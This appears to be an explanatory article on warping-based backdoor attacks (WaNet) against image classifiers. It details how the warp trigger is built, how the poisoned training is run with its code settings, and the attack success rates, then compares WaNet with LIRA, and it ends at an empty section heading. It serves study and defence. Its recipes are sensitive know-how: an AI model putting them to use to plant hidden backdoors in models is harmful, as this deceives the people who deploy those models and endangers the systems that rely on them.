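# Warping-based backdoor attacks on image classifiers: how they work, why they evade detection, and which defences have been tested

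## What is a backdoor in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, a type of traffic sign or a person's name. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into such a network. The network labels ordinary pictures correctly about as often as one without a backdoor. When a picture contains a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger, the network returns a label the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. In a warping-based attack, the trigger is a slight geometric distortion of the whole picture.

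The attack is possible because few people who use a classifier build every part of it themselves. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack, describes one user who sends data and a network design to an outside trainer and gets the finished weights back, and another who downloads a pre-trained network from a public repository and adapts it. Other users train the network themselves, but on a dataset that strangers assembled. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats this case as part of the standard threat model.

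Gu and colleagues also looked at how carefully people handled downloaded networks. In the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository, they found 22 linked entries with no checksum (a short fingerprint for verifying a file). One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this. Repositories may well check more now, but Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describe users who still build on models from sites such as Hugging Face without access to the data they were trained on.

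### The definition

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, the paper that introduced the warping attack, write the definition in one line. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a clean image and $y$ its correct label. Let $B$ be the function that inserts the trigger, and $c$ the function that gives the attacker's label. A backdoored classifier satisfies

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(B(x)) = c(y)$$

for clean images and their labels, or comes close to it.

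The left-hand equation protects the attacker because a user who receives a network normally tests it only on clean held-out images, so the test doesn't check the right-hand equation. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a backdoor, and sometimes lower. Their better-known example is a traffic-sign detector whose trigger is a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the version without a backdoor, but it labelled about 90% of stop signs bearing the square as speed limits. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

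An attacker creates a backdoor by picking a trigger and then training the network to respond to it. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a small perturbation that fools a network trained without tampering, so the attacker has to find a weakness the network already has.

The function $c$ usually takes one of two forms. In an all-to-one attack it is a constant, so every triggered image gets the same label, say "airplane". In an all-to-all attack, each class gets the next class's label: $c(y) = (y+1) \bmod K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. In digit recognition, a triggered 3 is labelled 4 and a triggered 9 is labelled 0. An all-to-all attack is harder because the network must still recognise the object to return the attacker's label, so the success rate should be capped at roughly the network's ordinary accuracy. Nguyen and Tran's results fit this. On a hard face-attribute task, their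 all-to-all network classified 78.73% of clean images correctly and gave the attacker's label to 78.58% of triggered ones. The all-to-one attack on the same task succeeded 99.33% of the time.

### Measuring an attack

Suppose a dataset has ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images (1,000 per class). The attacker inserts the trigger into 5,000 training images and relabels them all "airplane", so the poisoning rate is 10%. After training, an evaluator runs the 10,000 unmodified test images through the network. If it classifies 9,400 correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. The evaluator then inserts the trigger into each of the 9,000 test images that do not show airplanes and counts how many the network classifies as "airplane". If it does so for 8,910 of them, the attack success rate (ASR) is 99%. These numbers are invented, but Nguyen and Tran report similar results for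 their warp, with 94.15% clean accuracy and 99.55% ASR on a dataset with the same number of classes and images and at the same poisoning rate.

Evaluators leave out the real airplanes because even a network with no backdoor labels most triggered airplanes "airplane". Including them would give such a network an ASR of nearly 10%.

A defence can lower the attack success rate (ASR) without restoring correct classifications. If ASR falls from 99% to 5%, the network may now give triggered images their true labels, or it may give them a third label that is also wrong. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that implements 16 attacks and 27 defences, therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their original class.

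### Who trains the model

In a training-controlled attack, the attacker trains the network and gives the user the finished version. Gu and colleagues allow this attacker to do nearly anything, including adding images, changing the learning rate and setting weights by hand. The network only has to fit the design the user specified and pass the user's accuracy test.

In a poison-only attack, the attacker alters some of the training data and somebody else trains the model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a harder version in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, in which the attacker knows neither the network's architecture nor the rest of the training set and can add only a few images. They had in mind an insider on the team that collects photographs for a face-recognition system. In a dataset of around 600,000 images, 57 poisoned images containing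 a pair of purple sunglasses were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

Other authors make the same distinction in different terms. Wu and colleagues use "training controllable" and "data poisoning" attacks, and *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) uses "model-supply" and "poisoning-based" attacks.

The distinction determines which defences a victim can use. WaNet, as Nguyen and Tran present it, is training-controlled: the attacker has total control of the training process, and the customer deploys the delivered network unchanged. The customer neither sees the training data nor controls training, so they can't use defences that filter suspicious training data or change how the network learns. Nguyen and Tran therefore left such defences out of their evaluation, apart from one check in an appendix. WaNet also takes advantage of the fact that nobody will inspect the training set and that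 the attacker can change the training procedure.

Papers do not always agree on whether an attack involves only data poisoning or also control of training. Gu and colleagues wrote about a malicious trainer, but their method consists mostly of adding poisoned images to the training set, so Wu and colleagues classify it as data poisoning. A table in *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lists the adversary as the trainer in the attack of Chen and colleagues, whose paper focuses on an attacker with no access to training. A reader who recognises an attack's name in a results table still needs to check who trained the model in that experiment.

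### Triggers before warping

The BadNets trigger is a patch that overwrites a small fixed region of the image, such as a few pixels in the corner of a digit image or a square on a road sign.

Chen and colleagues used a blended trigger, which faintly overlays another picture $k$ on the whole image. The result is $B(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly $k$ shows. They used either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise as $k$.

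*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) describes an attack, known as SIG, that adds a faint sine wave across the image, which appears as stripes. The value added at column $j$ of an image with $m$ columns is $\Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m)$, where $\Delta$ is the strength of the wave and $f$ is the number of cycles.

ReFool, an attack by Liu and colleagues, makes images look as if they were photographed through glass. It adds a reflection, sometimes blurred or doubled, of an unrelated picture, and uses different reflections on different images.

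SIG and ReFool also leave the labels unchanged. They alter only images that already belong to the target class, because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is easy to notice when someone looks through the dataset. These clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because the network can learn the correct label from the object and ignore the trigger, whereas with a false label it has to learn the trigger, since nothing else in the image predicts that label. Barni and colleagues found that their attack on handwritten digits weakened rapidly once fewer than 20% of the target class carried the trigger.

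That 20% is a share of one class, so comparing it directly with other poisoning rates can be misleading. With ten classes of roughly equal size, it is about 2% of the whole training set. Abad and colleagues define the rate over the whole set, and by that measure defence papers most often use 1% and 5%. WaNet's 10% is higher than both. The size of the target class also limits the rate of a clean-label attack. In a dataset with 100 equal classes, poisoning every image of the target class gives a rate of only 1%.

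All four triggers add something to the picture that was not there before. Nguyen and Tran blame this added content for making earlier triggers easy for people to spot. An arguably more important consequence for defences is that the trigger exists apart from the image. Subtracting the original from a SIG image leaves the same stripes whichever picture one started with, except where pixel values have hit their limits. One can cut a BadNets patch out of one photograph and paste it onto another. ReFool's reflections vary, but each is still a layer from some other picture. A defender can therefore look for the trigger as a separate object and confirm a suspicion by placing the candidate on clean images to see whether the label flips.

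A warp only moves pixels already in the picture, so the change it makes depends on the picture. Wu and colleagues therefore classify all four earlier triggers as additive, and WaNet's as non-additive and specific to each sample. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) puts geometric warps in their own category, "transformation-based" triggers, alongside patches and blends.

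### Where a defender can act

A defender can step in at four points, and each requires access to different things.

| Point of defence | What the defender needs | Available if the attacker trained the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The dataset, before training starts | No |
| Training itself | The dataset and control of the training procedure | No |
| Finished model | The weights, and usually some clean images | Yes |
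| Incoming images | The running model and each image as it arrives | Yes |

A defender can search the training data for poisoned images and discard them. During training, the defender can try to keep the network from learning the trigger even though poisoned images remain in the set. Once the model is trained, the defender can look for signs of a backdoor, try to reconstruct the trigger, or alter the weights to try to remove the behaviour. The defender can also leave the model unchanged and try to reject triggered images as they arrive, but this check must be quick because it runs every time someone uses the classifier. Customers who can only query a model on someone else's server are left with this last option because they cannot inspect the weights.

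Research is spread unevenly across these points. Abad and colleagues classify nearly 60% of published defences as either working on finished models or checking incoming images, and 33% as acting during training. Methods that act only on the data before training are rare. Most defences assume that the defender has a set of trusted clean images. Abad and colleagues accept this as standard but object to the stronger assumption that these images come from the model's own training set, which people who download a model from a public repository seldom have.

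Users who adapt a downloaded network to a new task control some of its training, but this may not be enough to remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. The accuracy of a network adapted from an original without a backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

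### The datasets

Nearly all the evidence on warping attacks comes from a few public image collections:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in ten classes, 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10: colour pictures of everyday objects and animals in ten classes, 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, 32 by 32 pixels.
- GTSRB: German traffic signs in 43 classes, 39,209 training and 12,630 test images, which researchers usually shrink to 32 by 32 pixels.
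- CelebA: 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, three of which (heavy make-up, slightly open mouth, smile) Nguyen and Tran combine into eight classes.
- ImageNet: in its common form, ImageNet-1K, more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and by far the closest of the five to a realistic large-scale task.

According to Abad and colleagues, over 73% of defences were evaluated on the small datasets MNIST or CIFAR-10, while ImageNet-1K appears in about 20% of the papers.

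## How does a warp become a trigger?

WaNet's trigger moves the contents of a picture by a fraction of a pixel, with the distance and direction varying from place to place. Nguyen and Tran write the function that inserts it as

$$B(x) = W(x, M),$$

where $x$ is the image, $M$ is a warping field and $W$ applies the field to the image. The warping field is a map that gives, for each pixel of the output, how far away in the original image to look up its value. It holds a horizontal and a vertical offset for every pixel, which makes 2,048 numbers for a 32 by 32 image. The attacker generates one field at random and uses it for every triggered image, both during training and after the customer has deployed the network.

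### Why the warp is elastic

An affine transformation shifts, rotates, scales or shears a whole image and keeps parallel lines parallel. A projective transformation can also change the perspective, as if the photographer had moved to one side. Cameras often introduce both. Nguyen and Tran consider them unsuitable as triggers, particularly for physical attacks, because an image altered in either way can be identical to an ordinary photograph of the same scene from another viewpoint. A backdoor triggered by a three-degree rotation, for example, would fire whenever somebody held the camera slightly crooked.

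An elastic warp bends the image smoothly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet and pulled at several points. A camera is unlikely to reproduce one particular bend by accident. Nguyen and Tran add that elastic warps leave images looking natural, whereas non-elastic ones do not.

Their training procedure suggests another reason, which they don't discuss. They randomly crop and rotate the training images on all four datasets, and on CIFAR-10 they also flip them horizontally. This standard technique, called data augmentation, teaches a network to ignore such changes. A trigger made of a small shift or rotation would have to work against that training.

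### Building the field

Nguyen and Tran start from a coarse grid of $k$ by $k$ control points spread evenly over the image. For each point they draw a horizontal and a vertical offset at random between −1 and 1. They then divide all the offsets by their mean absolute value and multiply them by a strength $s$:

$$P = s \cdot \frac{R}{\operatorname{mean}|R|},$$

where $R$ holds the random offsets and $P$ the scaled ones. Suppose $R$ contained only the numbers 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.7. Their mean absolute value is 0.4, so the division gives 0.25, −0.75, 1.25 and −1.75. With $s = 0.5$, the final offsets are 0.125, −0.375, 0.625 and −0.875, whose average size is exactly 0.5. The division thus gives $s$ the same meaning for every random draw. Without it, one attacker's field could come out much weaker than another's by chance.

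The paper's main setting is $k = 4$, so $R$ holds 32 numbers. To get an offset for every pixel, Nguyen and Tran enlarge this grid to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which joins the known values with smooth curves. On a 32 by 32 image the control points lie about ten pixels apart, so neighbouring pixels move by nearly the same amount. Control points come from thin-plate splines, an older technique for computing a smooth deformation from points placed anywhere in the image. WaNet's points form a regular grid, so the simpler bicubic interpolation is enough.

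The last step is to clip the field so that no sampling point falls outside the image, since that could leave a suspicious black margin. The complete recipe is

$$M = \phi(\uparrow P),$$

where $\uparrow$ stands for the enlargement and $\phi$ for the clipping. With $k = 4$, 12 of the 16 control points sit on the border in the released code, and clipping sets any offset there that points outwards to zero. The finished field is therefore a little weaker than $s$ suggests.

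### Applying the field to an image

For each output pixel, the program adds the offset to the pixel's position and reads the original image at the resulting point. This method, called backward sampling, avoids the gaps that can appear when each original pixel is moved to a new position and some output positions receive no pixel.

Most sampling points fall between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four surrounding ones, in which nearer pixels count for more. This is bilinear interpolation. If the point lies a fraction $a$ of a pixel to the right of pixel $x_{00}$ and a fraction $b$ below it, the value is

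$$(1-a)(1-b)\,x_{00} + a(1-b)\,x_{10} + (1-a)b\,x_{01} + ab\,x_{11}.$$

A row of six greyscale pixels is enough to show the effect of a warp. The row is dark on the left and bright on the right, and every sampling point lies half a pixel to the right of its output pixel.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Warped | 10 | 10 | 105 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
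| Residual | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third output pixel is sampled halfway between a 10 and a 200, so it becomes 105. The first two pixels each average two 10s, and the fourth and fifth each average two 200s, so all four stay the same. The sixth pixel's sampling point falls outside the row, so clipping moves it back to the border, where the value is 200. The residual, which is the warped row minus the original, is 95 at the edge between dark and bright and zero elsewhere.

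The same reasoning works for whole images. If $u$ is a position in the image and $M(u)$ is the offset there, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$B(x)(u) - x(u) = x(u + M(u)) - x(u) \approx \nabla x(u) \cdot M(u).$$

The gradient $\nabla x(u)$ measures how quickly brightness changes around $u$, and in which direction. The residual is therefore roughly the image gradient times the displacement. In the row above, brightness rises by 190 over one pixel at the edge and the displacement is half a pixel, so the residual there is 190 × 0.5 = 95. The approximation holds when the displacement is small compared with the details in the image.

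The same field therefore changes different images in different ways. If the row runs from bright to dark (200, 200, 200, 10, 10, 10), the same half-pixel shift changes the third pixel from 200 to 105, a residual of −95. If all the values in the row are equal, the residual is zero everywhere. The direction of the shift also matters, because moving a vertical edge up or down changes nothing. A warped photograph of a clear sky is almost identical to the original, while one of a brick wall differs along most of its mortar lines.

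The residual of one picture also does not work as a trigger for another. Adding the first row's +95 to the third pixel of the reversed row would give 295, which is above the 8-bit maximum of 255, whereas warping the reversed row gives that pixel a value of 105.

### Fixed, sample-specific or dynamic?

WaNet warps every image with the same field $M$, but the resulting change in pixel values, $B(x) - x$, depends on the image. Descriptions of the trigger can therefore seem to conflict. Nguyen and Tran's conference slides describe the field, which they call "a fixed warping field". Two other sources describe the change in pixel values. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a software toolbox of attacks and defences, lists WaNet as "sample-specific". *FeatureRE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), the code for a defence that uses WaNet in its examples, concerns triggers that are "dynamic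 in the input space".

The label "sample-specific" also covers quite different attacks. BackdoorBox applies it to the input-aware dynamic attack. *Long Tailed Backdoor Attack* (2026) says that attack trains two additional networks, one to generate a trigger for each image and another to produce a mask for it. WaNet needs no such networks. Its field is the same for all images, and in the main setting the 32 scaled control-point offsets determine it completely. A defender looking for a warp therefore has far fewer numbers to recover than one looking for a separate pattern on each image.

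### How far do the pixels move?

Nguyen and Tran do not give $s$ a unit. In the released code, $s = 0.5$ moves the sampling points by about a quarter of a pixel on average, half as far as a reader would expect from the natural assumption that $s$ is in pixels.

The code applies the warp with a function from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. This function numbers positions from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other, whatever the image's size. On a 32 by 32 image, the 31 steps from the first pixel to the last cover 2 units, so one pixel is about 0.065 units. The code divides each offset by the image height $h$ before adding it to the grid of positions. An average offset of $s$ therefore corresponds, in pixels, to

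$$\frac{s}{h} \cdot \frac{h-1}{2} = \frac{0.5}{32} \times \frac{31}{2} \approx 0.24.$$

This is the average offset at the control points in each direction, before clipping. The largest offsets are about twice the average, or just under half a pixel. The half-pixel shift in the one-row example is therefore near the top of the range. An average shift would leave a residual of about 46 at that edge instead of 95. *FeatureRE* includes an adapted copy of the WaNet training script, which does the same calculation.

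The code's grid_rescale setting multiplies the whole grid of positions, and the figure of 0.24 assumes that this setting is 1. The documentation for BackdoorBench's *attack.Wanet* gives the example of shrinking the range from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5]. That would crop the picture to the central half of its width and height and enlarge the crop twofold, making the trigger far more obvious. Two experiments with the same $k$ and $s$ can therefore apply quite different warps.

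### Three ways to present a training image

After creating the warping field, the attacker trains the network on a mixture of altered and unaltered images. Ordinary backdoor training has a clean mode, in which images are unchanged and correctly labelled, and an attack mode, in which they carry the trigger and the attacker's label. Nguyen and Tran add a noise mode, which applies a perturbed version of the warp to an image but keeps its correct label.

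They choose a mode for each image at random, with attack probability $\rho_a = 0.1$ and noise probability $\rho_n = 0.2$. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the expected numbers are:

| Mode | Warp | Label | Probability | Expected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Correct | 0.7 | 35,000 |
| Attack | $M$ | The attacker's | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| Noise | $M$ plus random noise | Correct | 0.2 | 10,000 |

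In an all-to-one attack, about 500 of the 5,000 attack images already belong to the target class, so only around 4,500 get a false label. The 10,000 noise images have correct labels, so they do not count towards the 10% poisoning rate, although 30% of the images are warped.

Noise mode is meant to make the network respond to the chosen warp and not to anything simpler. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained without it learned pixel-level artefacts instead, which exposed them to a defence that searches a model for its trigger. They do not say exactly what these artefacts are, but blur is a plausible candidate because bilinear interpolation averages neighbouring pixels. For example, sampling a repeating row of 0, 100, 0, 100 a quarter of a pixel to the right gives 25, 75, 25, 75, halving the contrast. A network could learn that slightly blurred images get the target label without learning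 anything about how the field bends. Noise-mode images are also blurred but keep their correct labels, so blur alone no longer predicts the target.

Nguyen and Tran describe the noise they add to $M$ as Gaussian, which would follow a bell curve with no upper limit, but their equation draws each value from the interval [−1, 1]. Their code does the same, with every value in the interval equally likely. On a 32 by 32 image, the noise moves each sampling point by up to 0.48 pixels in each direction and by 0.24 pixels on average.

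The noise is therefore about as large as the warp. The warp varies smoothly over about ten pixels, while the noise takes a new random value at every pixel. The network has to return the target label for an image with the smooth warp alone and the true label for an image with the same warp plus noise.

Noise mode adds jitter to $M$ during training, which is a weaker test than the paper's description implies. Nguyen and Tran describe noise mode as using a random warping field different from $M$, and write in their slides that it should "guarantee the uniqueness of warping field". However, training never includes a different smooth field, so the network could in principle meet the training objective by responding to any smooth, jitter-free warp of about the right strength. The evaluation code does not rule this out, because it measures accuracy on noise images made the same way. A stricter test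 would apply newly sampled smooth fields and count how many images get the target label.

The code also differs from the paper's description by selecting and warping a fixed share of each batch (the small group of images that the network processes at once) during training, instead of preparing a poisoned dataset in advance. If the images are reshuffled on each pass through the data, as is usual, the same image can be clean on one pass and warped on the next. BackdoorBench likewise describes its version as modifying the data and training the network at the same time. Only someone who runs the training can do this, although BackdoorBox labels its own implementation "poison-only".

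Rounding slightly lowers the rates. In a batch of 128 images, 10% is 12.8, which the script rounds down to 12 attack images and then doubles to get 24 noise images. One pass over CIFAR-10 would include about 4,700 attack images, or 9.4%. The setting that controls the number of noise images, cross_ratio, is easy to misread. BackdoorBench's documentation calls it the ratio of noise images in a batch, but in FeatureRE's script it is the number of noise images per attack image. The paper's probabilities correspond to a value of 2 in that script.

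Researchers still use these settings. *Long Tailed Backdoor Attack* used the original code and the same two probabilities to train WaNet on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes have many more images than others.

### How well did the attack work?

Nguyen and Tran tested the attack in 2021 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA. They used 18-layer residual networks (a standard design for image classification) on the three colour datasets and a small convolutional network on MNIST. In the table, noise accuracy is the share of images with the jittered warp that the network still classified correctly. All figures are percentages.

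| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | Noise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | All-to-one | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 |
| GTSRB | All-to-one | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 |
| CelebA | All-to-one | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 |
| MNIST | All-to-all | 99.44 | 95.90 | 94.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-all | 94.43 | 93.36 | 91.47 |
| GTSRB | All-to-all | 99.39 | 98.31 | 98.96 |
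| CelebA | All-to-all | 78.73 | 78.58 | 76.12 |

The all-to-one attack succeeded on more than 98% of images on every dataset. Jitter on the same warp was usually enough to stop it: noise accuracy was between 0.6 and 2.3 percentage points below clean accuracy. (The paper's text gives CelebA's clean accuracy as 79.77%, which disagrees with its own table.)

The released code includes images that already belong to the target class when it calculates ASR, which inflates the result. On CIFAR-10, an ASR of 99.55% means 45 failures in 10,000 test images. If all 45 were among the 9,000 images from other classes, the ASR on those images would be 99.50%. The inflation is trivial here, but it would matter if a defender had removed the network's backdoor.

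Among the all-to-all results, MNIST has the largest gap between clean accuracy and ASR, at 3.5 points, even though digits are the easiest of these objects to recognise. Noise accuracy on MNIST is also 5.1 points below clean accuracy, so the network seems to have had some trouble distinguishing the exact warp from the jittered one. This may be because most of a digit image is flat background, where a warp changes nothing, so the network can only detect it along the strokes.

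Nguyen and Tran trained a CIFAR-10 network on each of eight random fields to check that their results didn't depend on one particular field. The average ASR was 99.40 ± 0.21%, with clean accuracy of 94.42 ± 0.08% and noise accuracy of 93.16 ± 0.43%. An attacker can therefore probably draw a new field for every network, at least on CIFAR-10, so a blacklist of known fields would be of little use to a defender.

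Nguyen and Tran varied the warp's strength $s$ and grid size $k$ on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy and noise accuracy stayed stable, while ASR was lower at small values of either and levelled off near 100% as they grew. They explain that a very weak warp leaves triggered images almost identical to clean ones, and since only a tenth of the images carry the attacker's label, the network treats those labels as mistakes in the data. A small $k$ may also lower ASR because, with very few control points, the field is close to a plain shift or stretch of the whole image, which is similar to the random crops that the network learns to ignore. Larger values make the warp easier to see, however. Nguyen and Tran judged it almost invisible when $k$ was below 6 and $s$ below 0.75, a range that includes their main setting of $k = 4$ and $s = 0.5$.

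They also tested whether the trigger still works after being photographed, by displaying 50 clean and 50 triggered images on a screen and taking pictures of them with a phone. The network classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and gave the target label to 96% (48 of 50) of the triggered ones. With so few images, the true success rate of the trigger could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to more than 99%. The result suggests that the warp survives the perspective changes and loss of quality from rephotographing. It doesn't show that an attacker could put the trigger on a real object such as a road sign, because the images were warped digitally before being displayed.

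All these networks worked on images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. The code divides offsets by the image height, so $s = 0.5$ gives an average displacement of about a quarter of a pixel at any resolution. Relative to the image's width, that displacement is a seventh as large on a 224-pixel photograph, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, as on a 32-pixel image. Edges in a larger photograph also tend to spread over more pixels, which reduces the gradient at each pixel and therefore the residual. An attacker might need a larger $s$ to get the same success rate, but Nguyen and Tran's attack results do not show how much larger.

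## How visible is the warp, and have later attacks improved on it?

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people can see the warp. They took 25 random traffic sign images from GTSRB and made a triggered copy of each one with WaNet and with each of four earlier attacks. For each attack, they mixed the 25 copies with the 25 originals and asked 40 people to judge whether each image was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per attack. The participants first learned how the attack worked and what its images tended to look like. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

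| Attack | Triggered images | Original images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Blended | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| SIG | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| ReFool | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| WaNet | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 |

People made over three and a half times as many mistakes with WaNet as with the next best attack, so the warp is much harder to see than earlier triggers. But participants could still often tell warped images from originals, calling 61.4% of the warped images fake and only 17.4% of the originals. Nguyen and Tran point out that the 38.6% error rate on warped images is not far from the 50% that guessing would give, but guessing would also get half of the originals wrong. The paper's conclusion that the images are "undetectable by humans" goes further than its data.

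A reviewer with this accuracy would still be of little use if triggered images were rare. If 10 of every 1,000 incoming images carried the warp, the reviewer would catch about six of them and also flag about 172 genuine images.

The two warped images that participants caught most often showed a circular sign that was not quite round and a sign whose right edge curved slightly. Real signs can have these flaws too, but few in GTSRB do. Road signs may be a difficult case for the attacker because people know what shape they should be. A frog has no exact outline, so the same warp might be harder to notice in CIFAR-10. On faces, the warp could be either easy or hard to notice. Nguyen and Tran ran the study only on signs.

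Other features of the study make it hard to generalise. Each set contained both versions of every sign, which probably made the warp easier to detect because participants could compare them from memory. Someone checking incoming images has no original. But GTSRB images are small, and their low resolution may hide a bend that would be obvious in a sharper picture. The 2,000 answers are also repeated judgements of the same 50 pictures. If one warped sign had fooled everybody instead of nobody, the error rate on warped images would have been four percentage points higher.

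### Scoring similarity by computer

A common way to measure visibility without human participants is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two images pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels and 255 is the largest possible 8-bit value. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher score means that the images are more alike.

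PSNR can penalise a warp that people would not notice. Take the row of six pixels from the earlier example (10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200), where a half-pixel shift changes the third value to 105. The MSE is 95²/6, or about 1,504, which gives a PSNR of 16.4 dB. Now leave the edge where it was and alternately add and subtract 10 along the row. The MSE is only 100 and the PSNR rises to 28.1 dB, although this change puts stripes across areas that used to be flat. PSNR considers every pixel separately, so it cannot distinguish an edge that has moved slightly from new content. (A whole photograph would score much higher than 16.4 dB after the same shift, since most of its pixels are not on a sharp edge.)

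Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is an attempt to get closer to human judgement. It passes both images through a neural network that has already learned to recognise photographs, and compares the network's internal activations:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\lVert w_l \odot \big(a_l(x)_{ij} - a_l(x')_{ij}\big) \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $a_l(x)_{ij}$ is the normalised activation vector at position $(i,j)$ of layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and the weights $w_l$ come from fitting the score to people's judgements of which images look alike. A lower score means greater similarity. Each activation depends on a patch of the image, so a slight shift of an edge usually matters less than it does in PSNR. Shifts still have some effect, because LPIPS compares activations at matching positions.

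Nguyen and Tran give both scores for example images warped with different grid sizes and strengths. They do not report averages over a test set or use the scores to compare WaNet with other attacks. They calculated the scores at 224 by 224 pixels, but none of their networks took images larger than 64 by 64. The user study is therefore much better evidence about visibility than these scores.

### Photographing a warped image

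The trigger still worked 96% of the time when Nguyen and Tran photographed images from a screen. This is somewhat surprising, because *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that backdoors are sensitive to differences between the trigger used in training and the one used later, and therefore proposed flipping or scaling incoming images as a defence. The random crops and rotations in WaNet's training may have helped. If Nguyen and Tran applied them after the warp, the network would have learned to recognise the trigger at slightly different positions and angles.

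A screen shows the entire warped image, including the background, but bending a real road sign would not warp the scene around it. The offsets in a warping field also depend on the position in the picture, so a bent sign would match the field only if the camera framed it much as the attacker had planned. The bends would also have to be small. If a 32-pixel-wide image covers 80 cm of the scene, each pixel covers 2.5 cm, and an average displacement of 0.24 pixels is about 6 mm. Nguyen and Tran's test is therefore more relevant to an attacker who can hold a screen or a print in front of a camera than to one who bends a real sign.

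### Learning the trigger instead of designing it

Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA*, which also appeared in 2021, object that WaNet's attacker designs the warp by hand and fixes it before training. Nothing in that procedure makes it the least visible trigger or the easiest one for the network to learn. In LIRA, a second network (the generator) learns the trigger while the classifier is learning to respond to it. For each image $x$ the generator produces faint noise $g(x)$, and the triggered image is

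$$T(x) = x + g(x), \qquad \max|g(x)| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed in any pixel. After a first stage in which both networks learn, the attacker fixes the generator and trains only the classifier.

LIRA returns to adding a trigger to the image instead of warping it, but the trigger differs from image to image. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a framework for detecting backdoored models, accordingly treats warps and LIRA as separate types of attack. A LIRA attacker also has to keep the generator to make new triggered images, whereas a WaNet attacker needs only the warping field.

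Doan and colleagues repeated the human inspection test with 25 signs and 40 people. Participants mistook 60.8% of LIRA's triggered images for originals and 40.0% of the originals for fakes, an overall error rate of 50.4%. They called triggered images fake about as often as originals (39.2% against 40.0%), so they were guessing. On this evidence LIRA is less visible than WaNet, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The error rates reported for WaNet and three older attacks match Nguyen and Tran's to the decimal, which would be very unlikely in a new study. Doan and colleagues probably copied the old figures and tested only LIRA on new participants, who may have been less observant or seen different signs.

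They also cite WaNet's "relatively large residual" as a reason people can sometimes see the warp. This argument has the same weakness as PSNR, because a warp can leave a large residual along an edge without looking wrong. The inspection test supports their claim better.

The gain in ASR was small because WaNet's ASR was already high. In all-to-one attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), LIRA reached 100% on every dataset, compared with 98% or 99% for WaNet. The largest gain was in the all-to-all attack on MNIST, from 95% to 99%.

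LIRA's noise may be too faint for some practical uses. Doan and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.005 and found no significant difference in performance between 0.001 and 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Saving the picture in such a file would round the change away, so an attack at that setting would work only if the attacker could feed unrounded numbers directly to the classifier. At 0.005 the largest changes are about 1.3 steps, so some of the noise would survive rounding, but heavy compression or a camera might still destroy it. Doan and colleagues' main experiments don't include a phone test like WaNet's.

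Two later attacks aim to evade both human inspection and automated detection. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* learns faint noise and trains the network to give clean and triggered images similar latent representations (the internal activations computed for an image). *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong et al., 2022) changes less than 1% of an image's pixels, each by a magnitude of 1.

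### Learned warps

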